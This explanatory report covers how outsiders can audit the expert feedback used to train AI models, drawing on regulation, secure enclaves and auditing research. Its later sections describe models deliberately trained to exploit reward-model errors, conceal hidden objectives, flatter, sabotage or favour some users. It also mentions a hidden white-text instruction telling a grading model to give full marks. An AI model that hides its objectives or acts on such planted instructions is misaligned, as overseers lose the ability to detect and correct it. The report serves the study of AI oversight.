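NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors in OpenAI's programme seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for such work, and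 that it expects to deepen the relationships. Informal messages could matter a good deal in auditing expert feedback. If a spreadsheet gives "low quality" as the reason for dropping a cardiologist, the messages from that week may show what the staff meant.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the principles the company set out in September. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to defend for a wrong drug dose, which patients may take while the company retrains the model.

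### What regulators can ask for

All these companies let the assessors in voluntarily. A regulator can have a legal right to records, though existing rules cover expert feedback unevenly.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to naming expert feedback. Annex IV requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document where their training data came from, how they selected and cleaned it, and how it was labelled. High-risk systems include software that scores people's credit and many AI-based medical devices. The authorities that supervise these systems can also demand the training data itself where appropriate, subject to security safeguards. If the nine cardiologists had trained such a device, an EU authority could ask to see their marks.

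A general chatbot usually falls under Annex XI instead, which covers general-purpose models. It requires providers to document how they obtained, selected and filtered their data, the number of data points, and what the model is designed to optimise. Providers of the most powerful models must also describe any fine-tuning and alignment work. Annex XI does not mention labelling or the qualifications of the people who do it, so a developer might satisfy it by writing a paragraph that states that medical professionals rated model answers. The EU's AI Office can request the documentation and further information, and the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

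Article 78 requires the authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may request only what is strictly necessary, must store it securely, and must delete it once they no longer need it. This addresses much of the companies' worry about leaks. But the public normally won't see the documents, and an authority may no longer have the experts' marks when someone questions a model years later.

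The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, so only the weaker of the two annexes applies for now.

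In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks more precise questions about experts, but only for medical devices. Makers of diagnostic software test it against a reference standard, the set of answers they treat as correct. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks how the maker established that standard. If clinicians set it, the FDA also asks what grading protocol they followed, how the maker collected their answers and settled disagreements, and how much the clinicians differed from each other and from their own earlier judgments. In older guidance on software that reads medical scans, the FDA also asks how many experts took part and what their qualifications were.

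An auditor would ask almost exactly these questions about the nine cardiologists. The public summaries of approved devices often include a phrase like "three board-certified radiologists", which gives the experts' number, specialty and certification without naming them. But the guidance is not binding and mainly concerns the data used to test a device. A general chatbot that its developer doesn't market as a device normally doesn't go through this review.

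US bank regulators have long expected banks to document the models they use for decisions such as lending. In their 2011 guidance, they asked for records clear enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and where it fails. They also expected banks to have knowledgeable people who hadn't built the model challenge it, and to get evidence from vendors about models they bought. The regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026 and left generative AI out of the new version. A bank that uses a chatbot to draft credit memos still has to manage the risk, but the new guidance does not direct it to find out which former bankers trained the chatbot or how they marked its answers.

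### How far auditors depend on the company

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that a financial auditor who had dated or lived with someone at the audited company would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also rejects Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because those examiners work for the government and a bank can't remove them.

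METR (May 2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of later evidence, but judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The same mistake could change a label in the cardiologists' data. If four cardiologists mark an answer safe, four mark it unsafe and one skips it, software that treats a blank as "safe" would turn a tie into a majority for "safe".

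In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR does criticise Anthropic in public, but it has not yet had to choose between publishing a damaging finding and keeping its access, which would be the real test of its independence. Even without payment, METR depends on AI companies because it needs access to advanced models to study them.

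OpenAI's pilot with Apollo shows how a company can limit an audit by controlling access. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI narrowed the project. Researchers at Nightingale warn that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, though Apollo can still tell the public about them. A contract guaranteeing the auditor's access for several years would help, and a legal right to the records would help more. Being a public body does not guarantee access either, since the US government's science agency has abolished some of the advisory committees that used to choose its outside visitors.

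Gyges's point about staffing applies especially to expert feedback, because there is so much of it. Two and a half people working 40 hours a week for eleven weeks, as METR did at Anthropic, have 1,100 hours. At three minutes a mark, they could read 22,000 marks. That would easily cover the nine cardiologists' marks, but only 2.2% of a collection of one million. A random sample that size would estimate the overall error rate very well, but if only 1,000 of the million marks concerned heart drugs, the sample would contain about 22 of them. The auditors would have to decide in advance which subjects were dangerous enough to read more closely.

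### Auditors who are not doctors or bankers

The organisations now working inside AI companies mostly specialise in how models behave. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be experts in assessing what advanced models can do, which is different from knowing whether a drug dose is safe for someone with failing kidneys. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

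An auditor without medical training can do much of an audit, such as recounting the votes, and could hire a cardiologist to check the medical reasoning. In finance, a retired credit officer could read a sample of the bankers' models. Companies already let in subject specialists as well as AI researchers. Anthropic, for example, works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks.

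Hiring a specialist brings back some of the problems of the original panel. The auditor's cardiologist may take fees from the same drug companies or rely on the same outdated guideline. She should disclose her interests as the nine panelists did, and the auditor should choose her without the developer's help. If answers are disputed because cardiologists themselves disagree, one specialist's opinion can't settle them, and the auditor should report the disagreement.

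### Reports that the public cannot check

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about the redactions in METR's November report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later and refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information because it could help other AI developers. She wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

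An auditor can examine redactions even if the public can't. METR read the full text of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) then assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons. Redactions also vary a good deal in importance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

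The public still has to trust METR's account of what it saw. Expert feedback should be easier to report on than the speed of a company's research, because the most useful figures reveal little to a rival about how to train a model. These include the number of cardiologists, their qualifications, their kappa, and the number of labels that changed when the developer dropped two of the cardiologists. An audit contract could bar the company from redacting these figures. The auditor could still miscount, so the contract should also let a second auditor, whom the company did not choose, repeat the count from the same records.

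## Checking the feedback inside a secure enclave

A second auditor who repeats the count has to read the same confidential records, but a short program could do much of the work without anyone reading them. It could confirm that nine different cardiologists each marked the same 100 answers, recount the votes, and report how many labels changed when the developer dropped two of the cardiologists. It could also recount a million marks in minutes, far more than a small team of auditors could read.

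If the developer runs the program, outsiders can't tell whether it used the agreed program and the real marks, but if the auditor runs it, she needs her own copy of the marks. A secure enclave is meant to be sealed off from both of them, and its hardware signs a statement identifying the software the enclave loaded.

### Secrets on both sides

Most proposals for outside checks try to protect the developer's secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that the evaluator has secrets too. They define the problem with sets. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it needs to learn from the other side. A developer D and an auditor A have a mutual privacy problem if both overlaps contain something:

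P_D ∩ R_A ≠ ∅ and P_A ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

Developers want to protect their training data, and the paper singles out human feedback as especially costly to collect. Evaluators also want to protect their test questions and methods, but they mostly test a company's model through the company's own systems and have to trust its promise not to keep the questions. As a warning, the paper cites Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, then changed how the emissions controls worked. An auditor of the cardiologists' marks could face a similar problem. If she flagged anyone who marked 20 answers in under five minutes, a vendor that knew this rule could space out the recorded times before handing over the file.

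Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to keeping evaluators' methods secret. The first is that the public should be able to see how evaluators work, to judge the quality of their tests. They reply that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators without publishing their methods. The second is that developers can help evaluators if they know the methods. After METR, then called ARC, audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped it find more if they had known its approach. Bucknall and colleagues would instead give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

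The second objection has some merit for expert feedback, because the developer's staff may be the only people who know whether a blank in the marks means "unsure", "skipped" or "lost". But they could explain this to the auditor, or give her a file of invented marks in the same format, without learning what she plans to look for.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance which software an enclave is running. It relies on two standard tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is the same kind of cryptographic fingerprint that could reveal a change to the cardiologists' marks. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which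 the chip uses to derive its private key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signatures.

If the auditor wants to check an enclave before the cardiologists' marks go into it, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The computer loads the enclave's software, from the lowest-level code up to the vote-counting program. It hashes each layer before starting it, and together these hashes form the measurement.
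2. The auditor sends the enclave a fresh random number, called a nonce.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce together.
4. The auditor checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the nonce is the one she sent, and that the measurement matches the approved one.

The nonce stops the developer from reusing an old signed statement. If the developer ran the approved program on Monday, saved the statement, and presented it on Tuesday while running a different program, the statement would contain the wrong nonce.

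The auditor also needs to know which program the approved measurement represents. A match shows only that the enclave is running some fixed program. Trask and colleagues therefore want the software built from public source code by a process that always produces an identical file. Anyone can then rebuild it and calculate the measurement, and a single person who gets a different result can expose a substitution. The chip's lowest-level software is secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that part.

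The marks then have to reach the enclave safely. When it starts, the enclave creates a new pair of keys and includes the public key in its signed statement. The developer encrypts the marks with that key. Only this enclave can decrypt them, so the cloud company that owns the machine sees scrambled data.

The result needs protection as well. Otherwise the developer could run the correct program, get an unfavourable result, and attach the enclave's certificate to a better one. To prevent this, the enclave signs the result together with hashes of the program and the data, so the certificate is valid only for that result from that program and data. To keep the developer from secretly replacing the result later, the signed result can then go into a transparency log, a public list that people can add to but can't change without others noticing.

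All of this assumes that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't collude, and that nobody has found a way into the enclave. Researchers have found ways into several enclave designs.

### Speed and cost in Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working version of this approach, built at the University of Cambridge for testing models. The protocol has three stages. In the optional first stage, the developer loads its model into an enclave, which compresses it and certifies that the small version came from the large one. In the second, the developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads encrypted test questions and code. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall result, and publishes a certificate that binds the result to the hashes of the model and the test. In the third, a user who asks the model a question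 receives the answer with a certificate showing that the model is the one the auditor tested.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which support ordinary processors (CPUs) but not the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run language models. It used a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic answers. They repeated the tests outside the enclave on two ordinary CPU set-ups and on a GPU. A token, the unit in the last two rows, is a piece of text about four characters long.

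| | Enclave, four CPU cores | No enclave, four cores | No enclave, eight cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The enclave had no clear effect on accuracy. With 500 questions, each MMLU score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the differences among the three CPU results could be due to chance. The GPU did better largely because it ran the model uncompressed.

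Running in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much per token as running on the same number of ordinary cores, and about 48 times as much as running on the GPU. The paper gives the ratio to GPU cost as 21.7, but that figure matches the ordinary four-core run, which cost $2.61 against the GPU's $0.12. At the measured speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

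Newer hardware has removed much of this penalty. Some GPUs now have their own enclaves, and Trask and colleagues cite the chipmaker NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% extra computing time. Adding up the cardiologists' 900 votes doesn't require a language model, so the penalty would barely matter unless the auditor also wanted to rerun the model that grades answers against the cardiologists' rubric.

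Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which one to trust. But every enclave then holds the secret data, and a thief needs to break into only one. A second enclave might be worth that risk for the cardiologists' marks, but probably not for a virologist's.

### A signed record for grant reviews

Expert feedback passes through several stages at which someone can change it, whereas a test of a model produces one result. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a record that covers a similar series of stages. In the paper, a public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to hide its rubric so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to it. An applicant who loses wants to know that the agency applied the rubric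 it had declared to the proposal she sent.

Before a proposal enters the enclave, software hashes the original file. It then removes anything a human reader wouldn't see, such as an instruction to the model to give full marks, written in white text on a white background. It records what it found and hashes the cleaned version. Inside the enclave, the model scores the cleaned proposal against the rubric, and the enclave signs a record of the whole process. A human panel makes the funding decision.

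The table lists the contents of the signed record. The right-hand column adapts them to the cardiologists, who are not part of Bicakci's design.

| In the signed record | With the nine cardiologists |
|---|---|
| Hash of the proposal as submitted | Hash of all 900 marks |
| Hash of the cleaned proposal | Hash of the 700 marks left after the developer drops two people |
| Hash of everything given to the model, including its instructions | Hash of everything given to the counting program |
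| Measurement of the model, rubric and software | Measurement of the counting program and its voting rule |
| The hardware's signed attestation | The same |
| Time, from a trusted outside service | The same |
| The scores and comments, with their hash | The overall results, with their hash |

A record of only the final 700 marks would give no sign that other marks had been excluded. Comparing the first two hashes would show that the file of expert feedback had changed between collection and counting, and an auditor could then ask for the log of exclusions.

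The agency also signs a list of approved hashes when it adopts its policy, and publishes that list in a transparency log. If someone loaded an old draft of the cardiologists' rubric by mistake, the draft would have a different hash, and the check would fail before training began. The check would not catch a bad rubric that the developer had approved. Bicakci claims only that attestation shows which model and rubric the agency used, not that the scores are fair or correct.

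If an agency could add hashes to the approved list whenever it liked, it could approve any program after the fact. Bicakci therefore prefers an independent custodian for the list, such as a regulator or a group of organisations. The architecture is a proposal, and Bicakci recommends measuring its cost wherever an agency wants to use it.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Practical trials have mostly used PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets people run approved calculations on data they can't see. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that outside researchers used it to study the video platform Dailymotion in 2023, and that there were similar projects at Twitter and LinkedIn. These projects grew out of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against extremist content online.

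In 2024 OpenMined tried an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used public stand-ins for the confidential material. GPT-2, an old open model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, replaced the institute's test questions. A researcher first wrote the test using made-up versions of both. Each organisation then reviewed and approved the code, and an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud ran it.

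The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which didn't matter with GPT-2 but would matter with a secret model.

In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study ways of testing AI when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The results will inform voluntary standards. In June, Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides enclaves, described work with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on tests that look at some of a model's internal activity without revealing its weights, the numbers that make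 up the model.

Google then let outsiders test one of its own commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that they had done so without seeing the model's weights and without Google seeing their questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't see the model's responses either. Previously, either the evaluator had to risk sending its questions to the company or the company had to risk handing over its model.

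In one test, AVERI, the audit institute that Brundage leads, used prompts from a reserve set belonging to MLCommons, an industry and research group that produces benchmarks. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. In the other test, the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Both tests ran in Google's cloud, and the MLCommons test used one H100 GPU.

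According to the technical report, which AVERI staff co-wrote with Google, OpenMined and others, AVERI encrypted the prompts before they entered the enclave and decrypted the answers when they came out. The enclave protected the material, and AVERI's own staff evaluated the answers.

Two parties can agree on a program if both can read it, but Google didn't want to reveal all the software that runs Gemini. Trask and colleagues therefore let a party hide parts of its code if software can verify that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. An auditor could use the same method to hide her rule for spotting careless cardiologists.

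The method did not fully work in the pilot. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system in the enclave, because each build requires private signing keys. And Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud, also used its own services to sign and verify the attestation report. An evaluator who trusts Google not to cheat deliberately is still protected against accidental leaks of its questions, but one who doesn't trust Google gains much less than the general scheme would offer.

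The trials in 2024 and 2026 protected test questions and model weights, but did not involve the human judgments used in training. Other projects are closer precedents. EleutherAI, an AI research group, describes a project in which an outside evaluator used PySyft to study a developer's private training data. The evaluator looked at mock data with the same structure, then wrote a specific query for the real data. Trask and colleagues cite MedPerf, a platform that tests medical AI on hospitals' data without the data leaving the hospitals. MedPerf has also run encrypted medical-imaging models in one of Google's enclaves.

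### The nine cardiologists in an enclave

The following design is an illustration that combines parts of these systems. None of the projects above used it to audit expert feedback.

The keeper of the identity file checks each cardiologist's licence and then registers one signing key for her under a pseudonym. One person can't obtain two keys without fooling the keeper. Every time a cardiologist marks an answer, her software signs the mark together with the hash of the answer, the version of the instructions and the time. If the vendor later changes "unsafe" to "safe", the signature no longer matches the mark.

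Signatures alone don't reveal a missing mark, because a deleted record leaves nothing to check. So when each cardiologist finishes, she signs a closing statement with the number of marks she made and a hash of them all. If she made 100 marks and the developer removes one, the remaining 99 won't match her statement.

The vendor then hashes the complete file and publishes the hash in a transparency log before the developer sees any marks. The developer can still drop people afterwards, but it can't pretend they never took part. The file should include a long random number so nobody can test a guess about its contents against the published hash.

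Meanwhile, the auditor writes the counting program using invented marks. These should include awkward cases, such as a blank or a cardiologist who changed her mind, so that the auditor and the developer can agree how to treat them. Both approve the final program, and its source code and measurement go into the log. On the day of the audit, the developer, the auditor and the keeper each check the enclave's attestation. The developer uploads the marks, the exclusion log and its final labels, and the keeper uploads the nine public keys. The program logs the start of each run as well as its result. If the developer tried five versions of the exclusion log and published only the best result, readers would see four more runs with no published result.

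The enclave would release only a short list of results, such as this one.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Marks with valid signatures | 900 of 900 |
| Registered cardiologists who took part | 9 |
| Answers marked by all nine | 100 |
| Marks made under the first and second versions of the instructions | 410 and 490 |
| Marks the developer dropped | 200 |
| Labels that changed as a result | 3, all from "unsafe" to "safe" |
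| Developer's final labels match the recount | Yes |
| Hash of the final label file | Published in full |

Two of these rows would need explaining. Almost half the marks came before a change in the instructions, so the auditor should ask what changed. The three altered labels all moved towards "safe". If each were equally likely to move either way, that would happen one time in eight, so it isn't good evidence of bias, but it would justify asking the developer to let an independent cardiologist read those three answers.

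The last row lets the auditor link the check to training by comparing the published hash with the one in the developer's record of the training run. If the hashes differ, the developer trained on a different file.

The list has to be fixed in advance because totals that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when compared. Suppose the program reports that 720 of the 900 marks were "safe", and a later query that leaves out cardiologist 4 gives 641 of 800. Subtracting one from the other shows that cardiologist 4 marked 79 answers safe. Repeating this for single answers would expose her whole record. Differential privacy could obscure individual marks by adding noise to the totals, but with only nine people the noise would overwhelm the results.

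With a fixed list, the developer has some control over the audit because it can refuse to approve an awkward question. The UK government's page on OpenMined's work, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, identifies a similar weakness in access systems that companies build for auditors, since the company can decide which audits the system permits. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to use the same counting program. The regulator would then need to negotiate the program only once, which would also save much of the time people spent reaching agreement in the 2024 trial.

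Counting can't assess the cardiologists' written reasons. One proposal, *Auditor in a box*, is to run an open-source language model inside the enclave, where it could repeatedly check a company's internal practice. It could read all 900 reasons and report how many seemed to contradict the mark beside them, without anyone outside seeing the text. The model might miss a subtle medical error or flag a sound but unusual argument, so the auditor should first test it on reasons that cardiologists have already checked.

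The main advantage over an appointed auditor's report is that other people can check the count. Byrne, the British committee chair, could not verify METR's work because Anthropic had redacted the evidence. With this design, his staff could check the enclave's signature, rebuild the counting program from its source code and confirm that it produced the published figures, without reading any of the marks.

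### Doing without a trusted chip

Two mathematical methods could replace some of the trust in hardware. One is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that they performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. The developer could prove that the 100 labels follow from the 900 committed marks under the agreed voting rule, and nobody would need to trust a chip's manufacturer.

Bicakci writes that producing such proofs for large language models takes far too much computing to be practical, and Schnabl and colleagues describe the approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. Counting votes takes far less computing, so these objections may not apply to it. They would apply if the developer had to prove that a large model had graded thousands of answers correctly. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two existing proposals for audits by zero-knowledge proof let the developer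 see everything the auditor does, so they protect only the developer's secrets.

In secure multi-party computation, several organisations calculate a result together without any of them seeing the full data. Suppose a cardiologist's "safe" vote counts as 1. Her software splits it into three random-looking numbers, say 37, 82 and 82, which add up to 201, or 1 if only the last two digits count. It sends one number each to the developer, the vendor and the auditor. Each of them adds up the nine numbers it receives for that answer. When they combine their three totals and keep the last two digits, they get the number of "safe" votes, perhaps 5, without learning how anyone voted. They could reconstruct the votes only if all three pooled what they had received.

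Multi-party computation works well for addition but becomes slow for anything as large as a language model. Bicakci suggests running the model in an enclave and using multi-party computation to combine the scores. For the cardiologists, this would let the developer train on the panel's labels without holding the individual marks, so a breach at the developer couldn't expose them. But the developer couldn't spot a careless cardiologist in its usual ways, because it could no longer compare one person's marks with everyone else's.

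## Testing the finished model instead of reading the feedback

The developer could keep the cardiologists' marks to itself and let outsiders test the finished model, instead of protecting the marks while a program counts them. A tester would ask the model about heart drugs and have an independent cardiologist check its answers.

Patients encounter only the finished model's answers, so a mistaken mark that changes none of those answers does not harm them. Testing also covers mistakes that did not come from the experts, such as errors in the model's initial training text or a grader that misapplied a good rubric. Anyone with an account can run a test, without the contract and permissions that an appointed auditor needs, and can repeat it whenever the developer updates the model. Testers who disagree can publish their questions for others to try. Testers never receive the cardiologists' names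 or marks, so a hacker who breaks into a tester's computer learns nothing about the panel.

Tests can find serious faults. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) checked whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would catch a model trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three such models and flagged neither of two benign ones. However, nobody had trained the sabotaging models to conceal what they were doing.

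### Mistakes that a large test can miss

A test can reveal only the faults its questions cover. Suppose the cardiologists' instructions ignored patients with failing kidneys, and the model now gets the dose wrong for 30% of them. If 1% of questions concern such patients, a random test of 1,000 questions will include about ten of these questions, and the fault will cause about three wrong answers. That lowers the overall score by 0.3 percentage points. If the model normally scores 90%, this drop is well within the standard error of about one point, so the tester would have no reason to suspect anything.

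If the model answers 30% of questions about patients with failing kidneys incorrectly, twenty such questions would produce at least one wrong answer 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.7²⁰). But the tester has to think of asking about kidneys. Someone who had read the instructions would have noticed that they didn't mention kidneys.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a test of how well auditors could uncover a fault that nobody had told them about. The researchers invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing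 whatever it believed reward models score highly. They also trained it not to admit this.

A model trained on the cardiologists' feedback could develop a similar fault if it learned to produce whatever the grader rewards, whether or not the dose is right.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three could examine the model's internals and a representative sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. After a period of open investigation, Anthropic gave the teams one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list any other behaviours with the same cause.

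The three teams with training data succeeded, and the fourth failed. The successful teams' methods included cataloguing the model's odd answers, searching the training data, and examining the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. All three found the small group of documents about reward-model errors and could then read the full list of errors or ask the model for it.

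The best-performing team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which autoencoder features became active, and found one that responded to the documents. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar to that sentence worked equally well. The autoencoder did better than the search on a harder problem. Searching for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe only turned up more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

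The game can't isolate the value of access to the training data, which Anthropic called crucial. The fourth team also lacked access to the model's internals, and its members may have had different skills. One reader who commented on the announcement doubted that they could match professionals at breaking models. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

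The game is also weaker evidence for reading expert feedback than it may seem, because its documents stated the answer outright. The cardiologists' file contains 900 marks and no explanation of what the model learned from them, so an auditor would have to notice a pattern in the marks.

### The replication and AuditBench

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model that anyone can study (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on Anthropic's documents about the 52 errors. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited many of the errors over answers that exploited few, and to conceal its objective. Like the original, it also exploited errors they had left out of this second stage.

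An automated questioner held 100 conversations with the model in each of several set-ups. The model almost never revealed its objective, even when the questioner already knew it. Two other methods prompt the model to write as someone other than the assistant. They had revealed information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's model, but both rates were near zero with the new model.

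The replication found one lead inside the model, a feature that was active both when the model exploited various errors and when it processed the documents describing them. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor might have overlooked it. The researchers did not run another game with human teams, and they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

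Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing tools on a larger scale. They gave each Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways and combined each with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

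| The investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus adjusting the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus many different openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many prompts to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many texts to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools used a second model to write varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques worked no better than conversation. None of the three requires access to the model's internals, which helps outside testers. But someone using a commercial chatbot normally can't write the start of its answer or switch off the chat format, so the 35.5% for ordinary conversation is closer to what the public could achieve.

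Sheshadri and colleagues found that talking to a model reliably revealed behaviours that appear in nearly every answer, such as flattery, but often missed those that depend on context. One model gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this until it had a tool that makes the model write the user's messages. Some of these messages were from supposed Anthropic researchers, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. A model that gets doses wrong only when a user mentions failing kidneys would be hard to catch for the same reason.

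Success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Averaged across the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. Models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. Training on the cardiologists' marks is more like learning from examples, so the lower rates may be the better guide. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more gradually. But the best models of late 2026 might make better investigators than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind them.

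### Working out what the raters rewarded

An auditor can also have software summarise what the raters rewarded, without reading every mark. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method for data in which people choose between two answers. A sparse autoencoder looks for ways in which the paired answers consistently differ, such as whether one uses bullet points or refuses a request. A language model describes each difference in words. The method then estimates how strongly each difference predicts people's choices:

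P(A is chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in their lengths. The function σ turns the total into a probability, α is a constant, and γ is the effect of length. A positive β means people tended to choose answers with more of the feature, after allowing for length.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. Their features predicted people's choices with a score of 0.672 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.766 for a conventional reward model. On LMArena, a site where users compare models, an answer that refused the request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, and the competing answer was often unsafe. The researchers reversed the labels on 1,000 such comparisons and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%),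 and its other abilities did not get worse.

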